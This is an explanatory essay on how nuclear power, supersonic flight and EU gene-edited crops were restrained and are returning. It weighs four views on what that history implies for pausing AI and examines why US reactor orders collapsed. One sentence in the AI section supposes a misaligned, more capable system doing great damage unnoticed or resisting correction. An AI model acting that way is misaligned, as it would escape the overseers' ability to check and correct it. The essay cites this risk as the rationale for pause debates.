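# Restrained technologies that later returned: nuclear power, supersonic flight and gene-edited crops, and what delay is worth for AI

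## The three technologies and why AI debates cite them

Governments, regulators, courts or voters held back nuclear power, supersonic passenger flight and gene-edited crops for years in at least some countries, and governments and companies are now trying to bring them back. In the United States, the owners of three closed nuclear plants are preparing to restart them. The US aviation regulator has proposed ending the 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land. In June 2026 the European Union adopted a law that will exempt many gene-edited plants from its rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). People debating whether to pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI) cite histories like these but draw opposite lessons from them.

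### Reactor restarts

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which produces steam to drive a generator. When an owner retires a reactor for good, it removes the fuel and begins decommissioning, the long job of dismantling the plant and cleaning up the site. In a reactor restart, the owner brings the closed reactor back into operation instead of building a new one. The nuclear engineer Todd Allen, in ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), compares this to starting a car that has sat idle for a few years. The owner has to bring back trained staff, check the equipment, secure fuel and ask regulators to restore the operating licence. As of October 2026, ABC News knew of no commercial reactor that had generated electricity again after its decommissioning began.

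Palisades, an 805-megawatt reactor in Michigan, may be the first in the country to restart after being slated for dismantling. Its former owner shut it in May 2022, and Holtec International took it over to dismantle it but later decided to restart it. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), Holtec had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies by 30 November 2026 and brought the reactor to "cold shutdown", with the cooling water at atmospheric pressure and below 93 °C. Holtec still has to heat and pressurise the water, start a chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power.

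Who restrained nuclear power, and how, depends on the country. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list that a research group on the future of AI last edited in October 2023, gives three starting dates. In 1964 a utility cancelled a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California. In 1987 Italy held a referendum on nuclear power, and in 2011 Germany decided to shut its plants, a policy known as a phase-out. None of this explains why the three American plants closed. They shut before their licences ran out, largely because their electricity cost too much, as ABC News reports. Restarting them reverses a commercial decision, so it is weak evidence about what happens after a government forbids something. (Whether regulation had helped to make nuclear power expensive in the first place is a separate dispute.)

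### Supersonic airliners

A supersonic airliner carries passengers faster than sound, which travels at roughly 770 miles per hour near the ground. Ordinary airliners fly at 550 to 600 miles per hour, according to *Supersonic Flight*, a page from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The best-known supersonic airliner is the British-French Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves along its whole length. As they travel, these merge into two, one at the nose and one at the tail, and people below hear a sonic boom, a crack like thunder.

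In 1973 the FAA barred civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special authorisation, using an ordinary agency regulation meant to limit noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes lifting the ban, explains that the agency restricted speed rather than boom levels because researchers could not identify a level of boom the public would accept, and the technology to monitor and control booms was too limited. Even in 1973, the agency noted that later aircraft might fly supersonic without a boom reaching the surface.

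The 2026 proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom. Operators could fly faster than sound if they showed that the boom raised air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one part in 19,000 of normal air pressure. In June 2025, the president had ordered the FAA to make the change.

### Gene-edited crops

A gene-edited crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered at a chosen place. The best-known tool is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) contrasts CRISPR with transgenesis, an older and cruder method that moves genes from one species into another. EU law calls CRISPR and related methods new genomic techniques, or NGTs. The new law covers two kinds, according to the European Commission's *New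 Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*. Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, and cisgenesis adds genes from a plant it could be bred with. Low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize are among the NGT plants already on sale or in advanced development outside the EU, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026).

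The EU restricted gene-edited plants through a court's interpretation of its 2001 GMO law, not through an outright ban. The law requires developers to obtain a risk assessment and an authorisation before selling a product, and then to trace and label it. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law covers organisms made with newer mutagenesis techniques, which were developed after it was passed. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and Parliament and the member states' governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. Plants with small changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding will count as conventional once officials have verified them. Plants with more complex changes and all transgenic plants will stay under GMO law. Until the new rules apply on 17 July 2028, every gene-edited plant in the EU remains subject to the old ones.

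| Technology | Start of the restraint | Step that eased it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1964 (Bodega Bay), 1987 (Italy), 2011 (Germany) | US federal loans for restarting closed plants, from 2024 | Palisades has fuel in its core but is not yet generating |
| Supersonic flight over US land | 1973 | Presidential order of June 2025; proposed rule of July 2026 | Final rules planned by mid-2027; research aircraft flying, no airliner in service |
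| Gene-edited crops in the EU | 2018 court ruling on the 2001 GMO law | Regulation adopted in June 2026 | Law in force, but its rules apply only from July 2028 |

### Restraint, delay, abandonment and return

Restraint is any deliberate rule, moratorium, phase-out or refusal that keeps a technology from being developed or used as much as it otherwise would be. It is hard to identify, mainly because nobody can observe how much people would have used the technology without the restraint. The 1973 ban certainly closed American overland routes to supersonic airliners, but we can only guess how many airlines would have flown them there, given the cost of fuel.

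Delay is how long restraint postpones a technology that people later develop or use. Its length depends on where the count begins. For gene-edited crops in the EU, the delay until the new rules apply in July 2028 is 27 years counted from the GMO law, 16 from the first description of CRISPR, or 10 from the court ruling. The 27-year figure makes little sense, since a law cannot delay a tool that nobody has yet invented. The 10-year figure is the safest of the three, but it leaves out the extra time seed companies and farmers will need after the rules apply.

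Abandonment is the lasting end of a technology's development or use, with no serious attempt to resume it. While a restraint is still in place, observers can't tell abandonment from delay. In 1994, for example, the FAA withdrew a proposed noise standard for future supersonic aircraft, saying it needed more research. An observer that year could not have known whether the ban on supersonic flight over land would be a long delay or permanent. The same is true of any restraint in place today, even one that has lasted forty years.

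A restrained technology returns in steps: a legal change, investment, a working prototype and use at scale. The steps can come in a different order, and a technology can complete one and fail at the next. Headlines about a "comeback" usually refer to only one of them.

Legalising a technology can itself take several steps. Under the new EU law, member states can still ban the growing of a gene-edited plant with complex changes after it has been authorised for the whole Union, according to EUbusiness. Opponents can also challenge a legal change in court. GMWatch's *Review 606*, an October 2026 bulletin from a group that campaigns against GMOs, reports that opponents are launching lawsuits against the EU law, and that in June the UK High Court found the British government's removal of mandatory labelling and tracing for gene-edited organisms unlawful. In the supersonic case, the proposed rule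 would allow only flights whose boom stays almost entirely off the ground, and a second rule on noise has yet to follow. *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says this may be too little to bring rapid investment.

The US Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three nuclear plants with a combined capacity of 2.25 gigawatts, Palisades, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. ABC News reports that two of the three have contracts with large technology companies that want power for data centres. The growth of AI is therefore one cause of the nuclear revival, which makes it harder to use the revival as an independent guide to AI's future.

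Two supersonic prototypes, neither of them an airliner, have flown while the law is still pending. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft designed to reduce the sonic boom to a softer thump, first broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026 (Bartels, *NASA's new supersonic plane notches key milestone*, 2026). By the end of October it had made more than 40 flights and reached 1.53 times the speed of sound (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026). Its team is now preparing the noise tests it was built for. Boom Supersonic, a private company, has flown a test jet called the XB-1, which *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) describes as the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier.

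By December 2026, none of the three revivals had reached use at scale in the places where the technology had been restrained. But nuclear power never stopped in the United States as a whole, and gene-edited crops were on sale elsewhere while the EU debated them. Restraint nearly always applies in some places and not others, and much of the disagreement over the lessons of these cases comes from people looking at different places.

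### The question about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Many researchers worry about that last case because people can check and correct the work of a weaker system, but checking gets harder when the system is stronger than they are. A system with the wrong aims might then do great damage before anyone noticed, or might resist correction.

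An AI pause would halt the development of more capable AI, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. A slowdown would only reduce the pace. Neither, by itself, would switch off the models people already use. The usual argument for a pause is that alignment research needs time to catch up. The usual doubts are that a pause would not hold, that its drawbacks would be too great, or that the extra time would achieve little.

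AI has too little history of its own to settle the debate over restraint, so both sides cite other technologies. AI Impacts, for example, has a list of cases in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not, compiled for a project on whether technologies are inevitable. Nuclear power in some countries is one of three cases the group had investigated, with an estimated value forgone of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. GMOs in some countries are among the plausible cases it had not investigated, and supersonic flight is not on the list. The nuclear entry runs "to Present", so supporters of restraint can cite the decades it covers, while sceptics can cite the Palisades plant, which now has fuel in its reactor core.

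These three technologies were chosen because they are coming back, so they cannot show how often restrained technologies return. The list they come from also includes the use of nuclear explosions in construction, which nobody seems to be reviving.

The three restraints also differ from an AI pause in purpose. Germany meant its nuclear phase-out to be final. The EU's GMO law allowed products that passed an approval procedure. The American supersonic ban is probably the closest match in form, since the regulator stopped an activity whose harm it could not yet measure or control and left open the possibility that better technology would justify lifting the ban. However, it set no date for deciding whether to lift it, and 53 years later the ban's replacement is still a proposal.

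People who want a pause for alignment research are already asking for a delay, so the return of restrained technologies need not trouble them. What matters then is whether restraint only delays a technology, or sometimes ends it or changes the form in which it returns. If restraint only delays it, the next question is what the delay is worth. For a power plant, the answer starts with the electricity it would have generated and the risks people avoided in the meantime. For AI, it depends heavily on what people would do with the time.

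## Four views of what this history shows

Writers on AI draw four conclusions from histories like these. Some think restraint only postpones a useful technology. Others reply that restraint can last for decades, and that a delay that long is valuable. Another group thinks restraint did more harm than good, so lifting it corrects a mistake. And some think high costs stopped these technologies, in which case their history is weak evidence about a technology as profitable as AI. Several writers hold two of these views.

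### Restraint only postpones a useful technology

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that people can put barriers in its way by banning or promoting particular technologies, but the water will still reach the valley floor. Their essay ends with a job advertisement, and the three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

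Much of their evidence concerns simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. If inventions arrive soon after their prerequisites do, stopping one inventor achieves little, because another is close behind. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs knew of the wheel and put it on children's toys, but never used it for transport. Similarly, restraint on reactors, supersonic airliners and gene-edited crops mostly kept people from using technologies that engineers and biologists had already invented.

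Barnett and colleagues make a narrower claim, which fits these cases better. They think efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it gives adopters "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though delaying or regulating it may be possible. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict strong encryption by classing it as a munition, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. They argue that human cloning is not a counterexample, because it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take many decades to give any country an edge. Drago calls this position unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that a technology nobody developed must have lacked a decisive advantage. That objection is fair when people judge the advantage after the fact, but the claim becomes testable if someone names the advantage in advance, as Barnett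 and colleagues do for AI.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, and many people know it for the claim that progress cannot be stopped. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the pseudonymous beff, derives a similar claim from physics. In beff's account, matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy, and life, intelligence and markets are successive ways of doing so. Central authorities, beff argues, understand a chaotic society too crudely to steer it, and by suppressing variety they lose out "on sufficiently long timescales" to societies that adapt. The prediction has no date, so a fifty-year ban is compatible with it. It is also of little use for predicting what will happen to a particular technology. Nuclear reactors are a clear case of matter arranged to capture energy, yet Americans mostly stopped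 building them.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offers a better mechanism. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Speaking in 2025 to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he accepted that individual choices and accidents matter a great deal in the detailed history of how a technology developed. But over longer periods, he argued, technology creates options and "military–economic competition" forces groups to take them. Groups compete for money and territory, so when one gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

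His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. The restraint lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe could not have waited so long.

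Dafoe's argument helps to predict which restraints will break. Giving up guns exposes a country to neighbours who keep them, but giving up supersonic airliners or gene-edited wheat creates no such danger. So the argument gives little reason to expect these two to return quickly, and they haven't. Nuclear power is slightly different, because technology companies competing over AI now want the electricity. Japan's policy did only postpone firearms, but it outlived six or seven generations, so for someone born under it in 1650, postponing them was little different from preventing them.

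### Restraint can last, and delay is worth having

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, counts the same Japanese firearms ban as evidence for the opposite view. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he collects cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that looked strategically promising. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

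Maas thinks we undercount cases of restraint. Histories of the twentieth century cover the weapons that governments built, but those they decided against get little mention outside specialist books. When historians do find one, they may assume that it could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Both points are plausible, but we can't infer from them how common restraint is. Maas's list also mixes restraint with other reasons for not building a technology. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody saw the opportunity, and the nuclear-powered aircraft was abandoned partly because of its cost. Maas acknowledges that the reasons are often hard to separate.

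He is also cautious about AI. He writes that restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged these conditions weaker or absent for AI. But public dislike of AI has grown since 2022. Members of both American parties have proposed a federal moratorium on new data centres, which train and run AI models, as the Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition* reports disapprovingly.

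Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) for people who already feared AI but dismissed slowing it down as futile or extreme. She lists valuable technologies that she guesses have moved much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and a good deal of medical research. For several of them, countries with quite different cultures became similarly cautious, and for cloning they did so without any explicit agreement.

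She also argues that economic incentives are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time, and nobody opposed developing the drug, so a large incentive doesn't guarantee quick development.

Grace's most useful point against the first view is her suspicion that people reason as if a pause that cannot last forever lasts "essentially zero time". Someone can accept that a technology will eventually arrive and still care a great deal whether it takes five years or fifty.

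What about competition? Grace uses simple games to question whether rivals would have to race. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is also a chance of destroying everything, which costs each player ten units. With that chance at 50%, the average results for one player are these:

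| Player's choice | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best to copy the other, so if both expect restraint, neither gains by breaking it. This holds only when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below that range building is always better, and above it building never is. Grace says she made up the stakes, and different stakes would move both limits. But the example shows that Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition forces people to adopt a technology, assumes they expect to survive having it. Steamships, reactors and airliners didn't threaten their owners on anything like this scale, so we can't learn from the historical cases how governments would behave if they believed that building AI might destroy them too.

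Nuclear power is the central example in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which responds to the fear that stopping AI for long would require a police state or cause some other disaster. US regulators kept adding requirements until new nuclear plants became uneconomical, and the rest of the economy kept growing, though probably a little more slowly. Someone told in 1978 that the country would build no new plant until 2023 might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. These dates somewhat exaggerate the gap, because they run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, and AI Impacts concedes that builders finished a reactor in 2016 that they had begun in 1973.

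AI Impacts also thinks the American rules slowed nuclear research worldwide, since countries still build reactors based on designs from before 1970. It argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, it typically doesn't move abroad. This would mean the next inventor may not be close behind, which conflicts with the argument from simultaneous discovery. Even so, AI Impacts finds historical evidence mainly for pauses of about 50 years, which is little help in judging whether one could last for 1,000.

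In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett warned that a temporary halt to AI could become indefinite. He pointed to Germany's nuclear moratorium in 2011, and to the United States, where building a reactor is legal but nuclear capacity has been flat since about 1990. Two years later he and his co-authors called full automation inevitable. The two positions are consistent only if something "inevitable" can take as long as a working life to arrive, and the length of that wait is what matters to most people deciding whether to support a pause.

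Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believe that superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it with current methods, will kill everyone. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer that Americans slow things down all the time. The United States regulates drugs, housing and nuclear power, and every state requires hair stylists to pass an exam. Soares and Yudkowsky think much of this regulation is foolish. They cite nuclear power as proof that a government can stop a technology, but they think the United States should not have stopped this one. In their view, the country "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry" with onerous rules, and they would like people to build more reactors.

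This position is consistent, because a political system can be able to stop technologies and still choose the wrong ones. But the record is awkward for Soares and Yudkowsky, because a system that stopped the wrong technologies may also stop the wrong parts of AI, or stop the right parts for too short a time. They also accept that nuclear plants frightened people who associated them with atomic bombs, while people associate AI with useful chatbots. They therefore put their hopes in more people coming to understand the danger.

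They would restrain only part of AI, leaving today's chatbots in use and making exceptions for medicine. Keep the Future Human, an essay that calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate", would likewise cap AI's general ability at roughly the human level and permit a large industry below that cap. The proposed American rule on supersonic flight is also narrow, limiting the sonic boom but not the speed. Fewer people have a reason to fight a narrow limit, but somebody has to decide where to set it, and in 1973 researchers could not say what level of boom the public would accept.

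### Restraint did harm, and its end is a correction

Some people who want AI to go faster share Soares and Yudkowsky's low opinion of nuclear regulation. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* contrasts the stalled American industry with China's, which operates 61 reactors, is building 39 more and has had at least ten approved each year since 2022. On this view, the United States lost skills as well as electricity when it stopped building reactors, and moratoriums on data centres would repeat the mistake. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued more broadly in an October 2023 manifesto that regulation had caused human ingenuity to stagnate and that accelerating technology, above all AI, was the only way forward.

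Some of the evidence that restraint does harm comes from people who favour slowing AI. Grace notes that the US drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved, or when researchers would have found one that worked, partly because the ban prevented trials that could have helped answer those questions.

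The same problem may have affected supersonic flight. The ban kept manufacturers from selling aircraft for American overland routes, which gave them less reason to pay for quieter designs, so it may have prolonged the noise problem that helped to justify it. European seed companies were in a similar position, since a firm that never expects to sell a gene-edited potato at home has little reason to spend years testing it there.

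A return is a correction only if the restraint was wrong when governments imposed it, though, and the return alone doesn't show that, because circumstances change. NASA now has an aircraft designed to turn the sonic boom into a thump, so a speed limit on aircraft could have been sensible in 1973 and pointless in 2026. Data centres have created a demand for electricity that the owners of closed reactors did not foresee. To show that a restraint did harm, one has to compare what people lost with the risks they avoided, decade by decade.

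This view is also hard to reconcile with the first one, although people who want faster AI often use both. If regulation deprived Americans of cheap nuclear electricity for half a century, then restraint is powerful. The usual reply is that it is powerful only at home. *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* argues that the United States can pause the siting of data centres but cannot stop China from continuing. That is a reason against a pause by one country, but it does not settle what an agreement between the two could do.

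### Cost decided these cases

The last view is that most of this history has little bearing on AI. The three American reactors now being prepared to restart had closed largely because their electricity cost too much. Concorde was always allowed to fly at full speed over the ocean, yet no airline has flown a supersonic plane since 2003. If these technologies were poor business anyway, we can learn little from the rules against them about holding back something that people badly want.

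Barnett and colleagues hold both the first view and a version of this one. They accept that governments constrained nuclear energy, but say this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job at a similar price. One could add that supersonic aircraft and gene-edited wheat also have substitutes in slower aircraft and ordinary wheat. They think nuclear weapons are the real test because nothing can substitute for them, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They expect AI to follow the same pattern as the weapons, because a machine could in principle do any task and a country that refused AI would fall far behind.

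However, costs depend partly on regulation and investment. AI Impacts attributes the high price of American reactors to accumulating regulations. If that is correct, the regulations restrained nuclear power by making it more expensive. Drago gives the opposite example of renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete, and which is now among the cheaper ways to make electricity. He describes nuclear power as "once feasible, now too expensive compared to the alternatives". A delay may therefore outlast the rule that caused it, because the alternatives improve in the meantime.

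Gene-edited crops fit this view worst. Developers were selling them outside the EU while the EU's approval rules still applied to them, so it is hard to argue that nobody could sell them at a profit. The view fits supersonic flight better, because the ban closed some routes and the economics look poor on the rest.

The profitability of future AI is also uncertain. Existing models earn money, which makes restraint harder, as Maas's conditions suggest, but a pause would apply to models that nobody has built yet. Grace argues that a type of AI that would probably destroy its makers is worthless to them, so they have no economic reason to build it. This would restrain developers only if they believed the danger was that high before they built the system. A company that puts the danger at 5% and the profits in the trillions will see an ordinary, if risky, investment.

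### Where the four views part

The disagreement is partly about what stopped each technology. For nuclear power, it helps to compare countries and periods with stricter and looser regulation. If reactors became expensive under both, the American case is a much weaker example of restraint, whichever side cites it. The cost view loses its best example if reactors stayed cheap where regulators didn't change the rules.

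Another part of the disagreement is about how complete the return is. People who say restraint only postpones a technology need to show that it has returned to widespread use, not just that a law has changed or a few plants have restarted. Their opponents can't treat every unfinished return as proof that restraint is permanent.

The views also differ on why some restraint lasts. Dafoe emphasizes whether rivals gain power from the technology, while Barnett and colleagues emphasize whether good substitutes exist. Grace puts more weight on shared opinion, and AI Impacts on the concentration of invention in a few places. Europe's restraint on gene-edited crops can help distinguish between these explanations, because farmers and seed companies elsewhere were free to use the technology throughout, yet the EU did not change its law until 2026.

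Finally, the history is least helpful on what the extra time was good for. NASA used part of the supersonic delay to work on a quieter aircraft, and supporters of an AI pause hope alignment researchers would use the time in roughly the same way. Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier disagree in *The problem with pausing data centers*, arguing that limiting computing power "doesn't buy time for safety" and merely lets politicians ration progress. Whether they are right depends on how much safety research people can do with existing models and how much requires the more capable ones that a pause would prevent.

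## Why reactor building stalled

Whether nuclear power was restrained or simply cost too much depends on why utilities stopped ordering reactors. American utilities had almost stopped by 1975, before the accident and the safety rules that people often blame. The accident, in which part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, happened in March 1979, and the rules followed it.

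### Orders fell before the accident

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, from the US government's energy statistics agency, gives orders and cancellations for each year. Added up by period, they look like this:

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 |
| 1965–1971 | 116 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
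| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 |

Reactor orders peaked at 42 in 1973 and fell to four in 1975. Of the 124 cancellations, 53 (43%) came before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to Koomey and Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. So the Three Mile Island accident can't have caused the collapse in orders, though it may have contributed to the cancellation of plants already under construction.

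The industry kept growing long after orders stopped, because utilities were still completing the plants they had ordered. The number of working reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, and their share of American electricity rose from 11% to 19%.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of the timing. Demand had grown by about 7% a year since around 1960, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth settled at around 3%. Over ten years, 7% growth nearly doubles demand, while 3% adds about a third, so utilities had ordered far more plants than they would need. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, but Koomey and Hultman calculate that the margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed at 30% or more until 1984.

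Inflation also made it harder for many utilities to raise capital, and they put off reactors in particular because these were so expensive and slow to build. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

In *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), the federal statistics agency examined the reasons utilities gave for cancelling 100 reactors by the end of 1982. Many utilities gave more than one reason. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half the cancellations, and lack of finance to 44. Changing rules and licensing delays contributed to 37, but were never the only reason. In 18 cases, another source of electricity had become more attractive. State authorities blocked six reactors by refusing a certificate. Their reasons for such refusals included low demand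 and high cost as well as political opposition.

These counts probably understate the effect of regulation, because it could also contribute to the other reasons for cancelling. As the agency points out, rules that lengthen construction make a plant more expensive, and so harder to finance and less competitive with coal. Utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Slow demand should have hurt both kinds of plant, so reactors must have had additional problems.

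### How new rules raised the cost of a plant

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, utilities rushed to build new reactors before they had learned much from the previous generation. Some began construction with as little as 10% of the design complete, according to Koomey and Hultman. A new rule on fire protection or backup cooling could then apply to a half-built plant. Engineers had to revise the drawings, and crews had to wait for them or redo finished work. The utility kept paying its engineers and supervisors during the delay, and a longer job gave the regulator more time to issue another rule. The plant earned nothing until it opened, while interest built up on the money already spent.

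Because interest matters so much, analysts often separate it from the rest of the bill. A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost if builders could finish it in a single night, so it includes no interest. Suppose that a plant has an overnight cost of C, and that the utility borrows this in equal amounts at the end of each year for T years, at an interest rate of r. When the plant opens, the utility owes:

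C/T × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / r

Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported that the average time to build an American plant had grown from about seven years in 1970 to twelve around the end of the decade. Take a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion and an interest rate of 10%. The third column assumes that new rules also add a quarter to the work:

| $ million | 7 years | 12 years | 12 years, a quarter more work |
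|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Interest | 355 | 782 | 978 |
| Total | 1,355 | 1,782 | 2,228 |

Five extra years raise the total by 31% without changing anything in the plant. With the additional work, the total is 64% above the original plan. The interest rate makes a large difference. At 5% the five years would add only 14%, and at 15% they would add 53%. American rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, just as many utilities were struggling to finish their reactors. (The example ignores inflation, which would have reduced the real burden of the debt.)

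The arithmetic is the same whoever causes the delay. Koomey and Hultman think some utilities slowed construction because they did not need the electricity yet. Long building times are therefore poor evidence of heavy regulation unless we also know why each plant was late.

### What the cost studies found

Costs were already rising before Three Mile Island. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts the cost of a typical plant, excluding interest and in 1982 dollars, at $430 per kilowatt of capacity for one finished in 1971 and $1,020 for one finished in 1978.

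The same chapter compares two reactors that Florida Power & Light built at St. Lucie, which it intended to be identical except for regulatory changes and some improvements in construction management. The second, completed in 1983, cost about 50% more than the first, completed in 1976, after adjusting for inflation. For comparison, utilities expected plants due to open between 1983 and 1987 to have a median cost of $1,725 per kilowatt, 69% more than the typical 1978 plant. This suggests that new rules caused a good part of the later increase, though one pair of reactors isn't enough to settle the question.

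The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that the cost of building American reactors jumped twice, each time after a wave of new requirements. In a 1971 case about Maryland's Calvert Cliffs plant, a federal appeals court ruled that regulators had to fully apply a new environmental law when licensing reactors. Reactors completed under the rules that followed took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. After the Three Mile Island accident, the regulator paused licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements. Plants completed after that cost about three times as much as those completed in the previous eight years.

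The timing supports this argument for costs, but less so for orders. Utilities ordered 80 reactors in 1972 and 1973, more than in any other two years, so the Calvert Cliffs ruling did not deter them at the time. They may not yet have realised how much the new rules would cost them.

If regulation was the main reason costs rose, they should have risen less in countries with different rules. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, is the best-known attempt to check this. It covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58% of all reactors ever built. American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. Costs rose much more slowly in many of the other countries,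 and in some countries and periods they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that overnight costs leave out interest, and so hide much of what slow construction adds to the cost. They say the French figures also omit €10 billion in engineering, labour and other costs, and that including this and all the interest raises the total from €73 billion to €106 billion. They dismiss the falling costs of early American reactors, many of them small demonstration plants, as irrelevant to modern ones. Since then, only South Korea's costs appear to have fallen, and those figures come from its own nuclear utility and have not been independently audited.

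Both groups accept that costs rose in most of these countries from the 1970s and that the American increase was unusually steep. The general rise suggests that large reactors built on site are hard to build cheaply under any regulator. American regulation could explain much of the additional American rise, but so could the way American utilities organised and financed construction. The other countries do not show what would have happened without stricter rules, because many of them tightened theirs too.

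*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of a single American reactor design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72% of the increase in cost. The government engineers who compiled the original data blamed new safety rules, repeated redesign, rework and low morale, among other things. But interviews with construction workers suggested that poor management was also a cause. The workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews.

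Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated how much each cause contributed to the rise in the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, between 1976 and 2017. Safety inspections and similar interference with construction accounted for roughly 30% of the increase. Research and redesign accounted for about another 30%, and some of that was also for safety, so the full share due to safety was probably higher. The 30% figure can't be applied to a whole plant, because the direct cost of this building was only 3–4% of the total. The comparison also begins in 1976, after orders had collapsed, so it is better evidence of why utilities struggled to finish plants than of why they stopped buying them.

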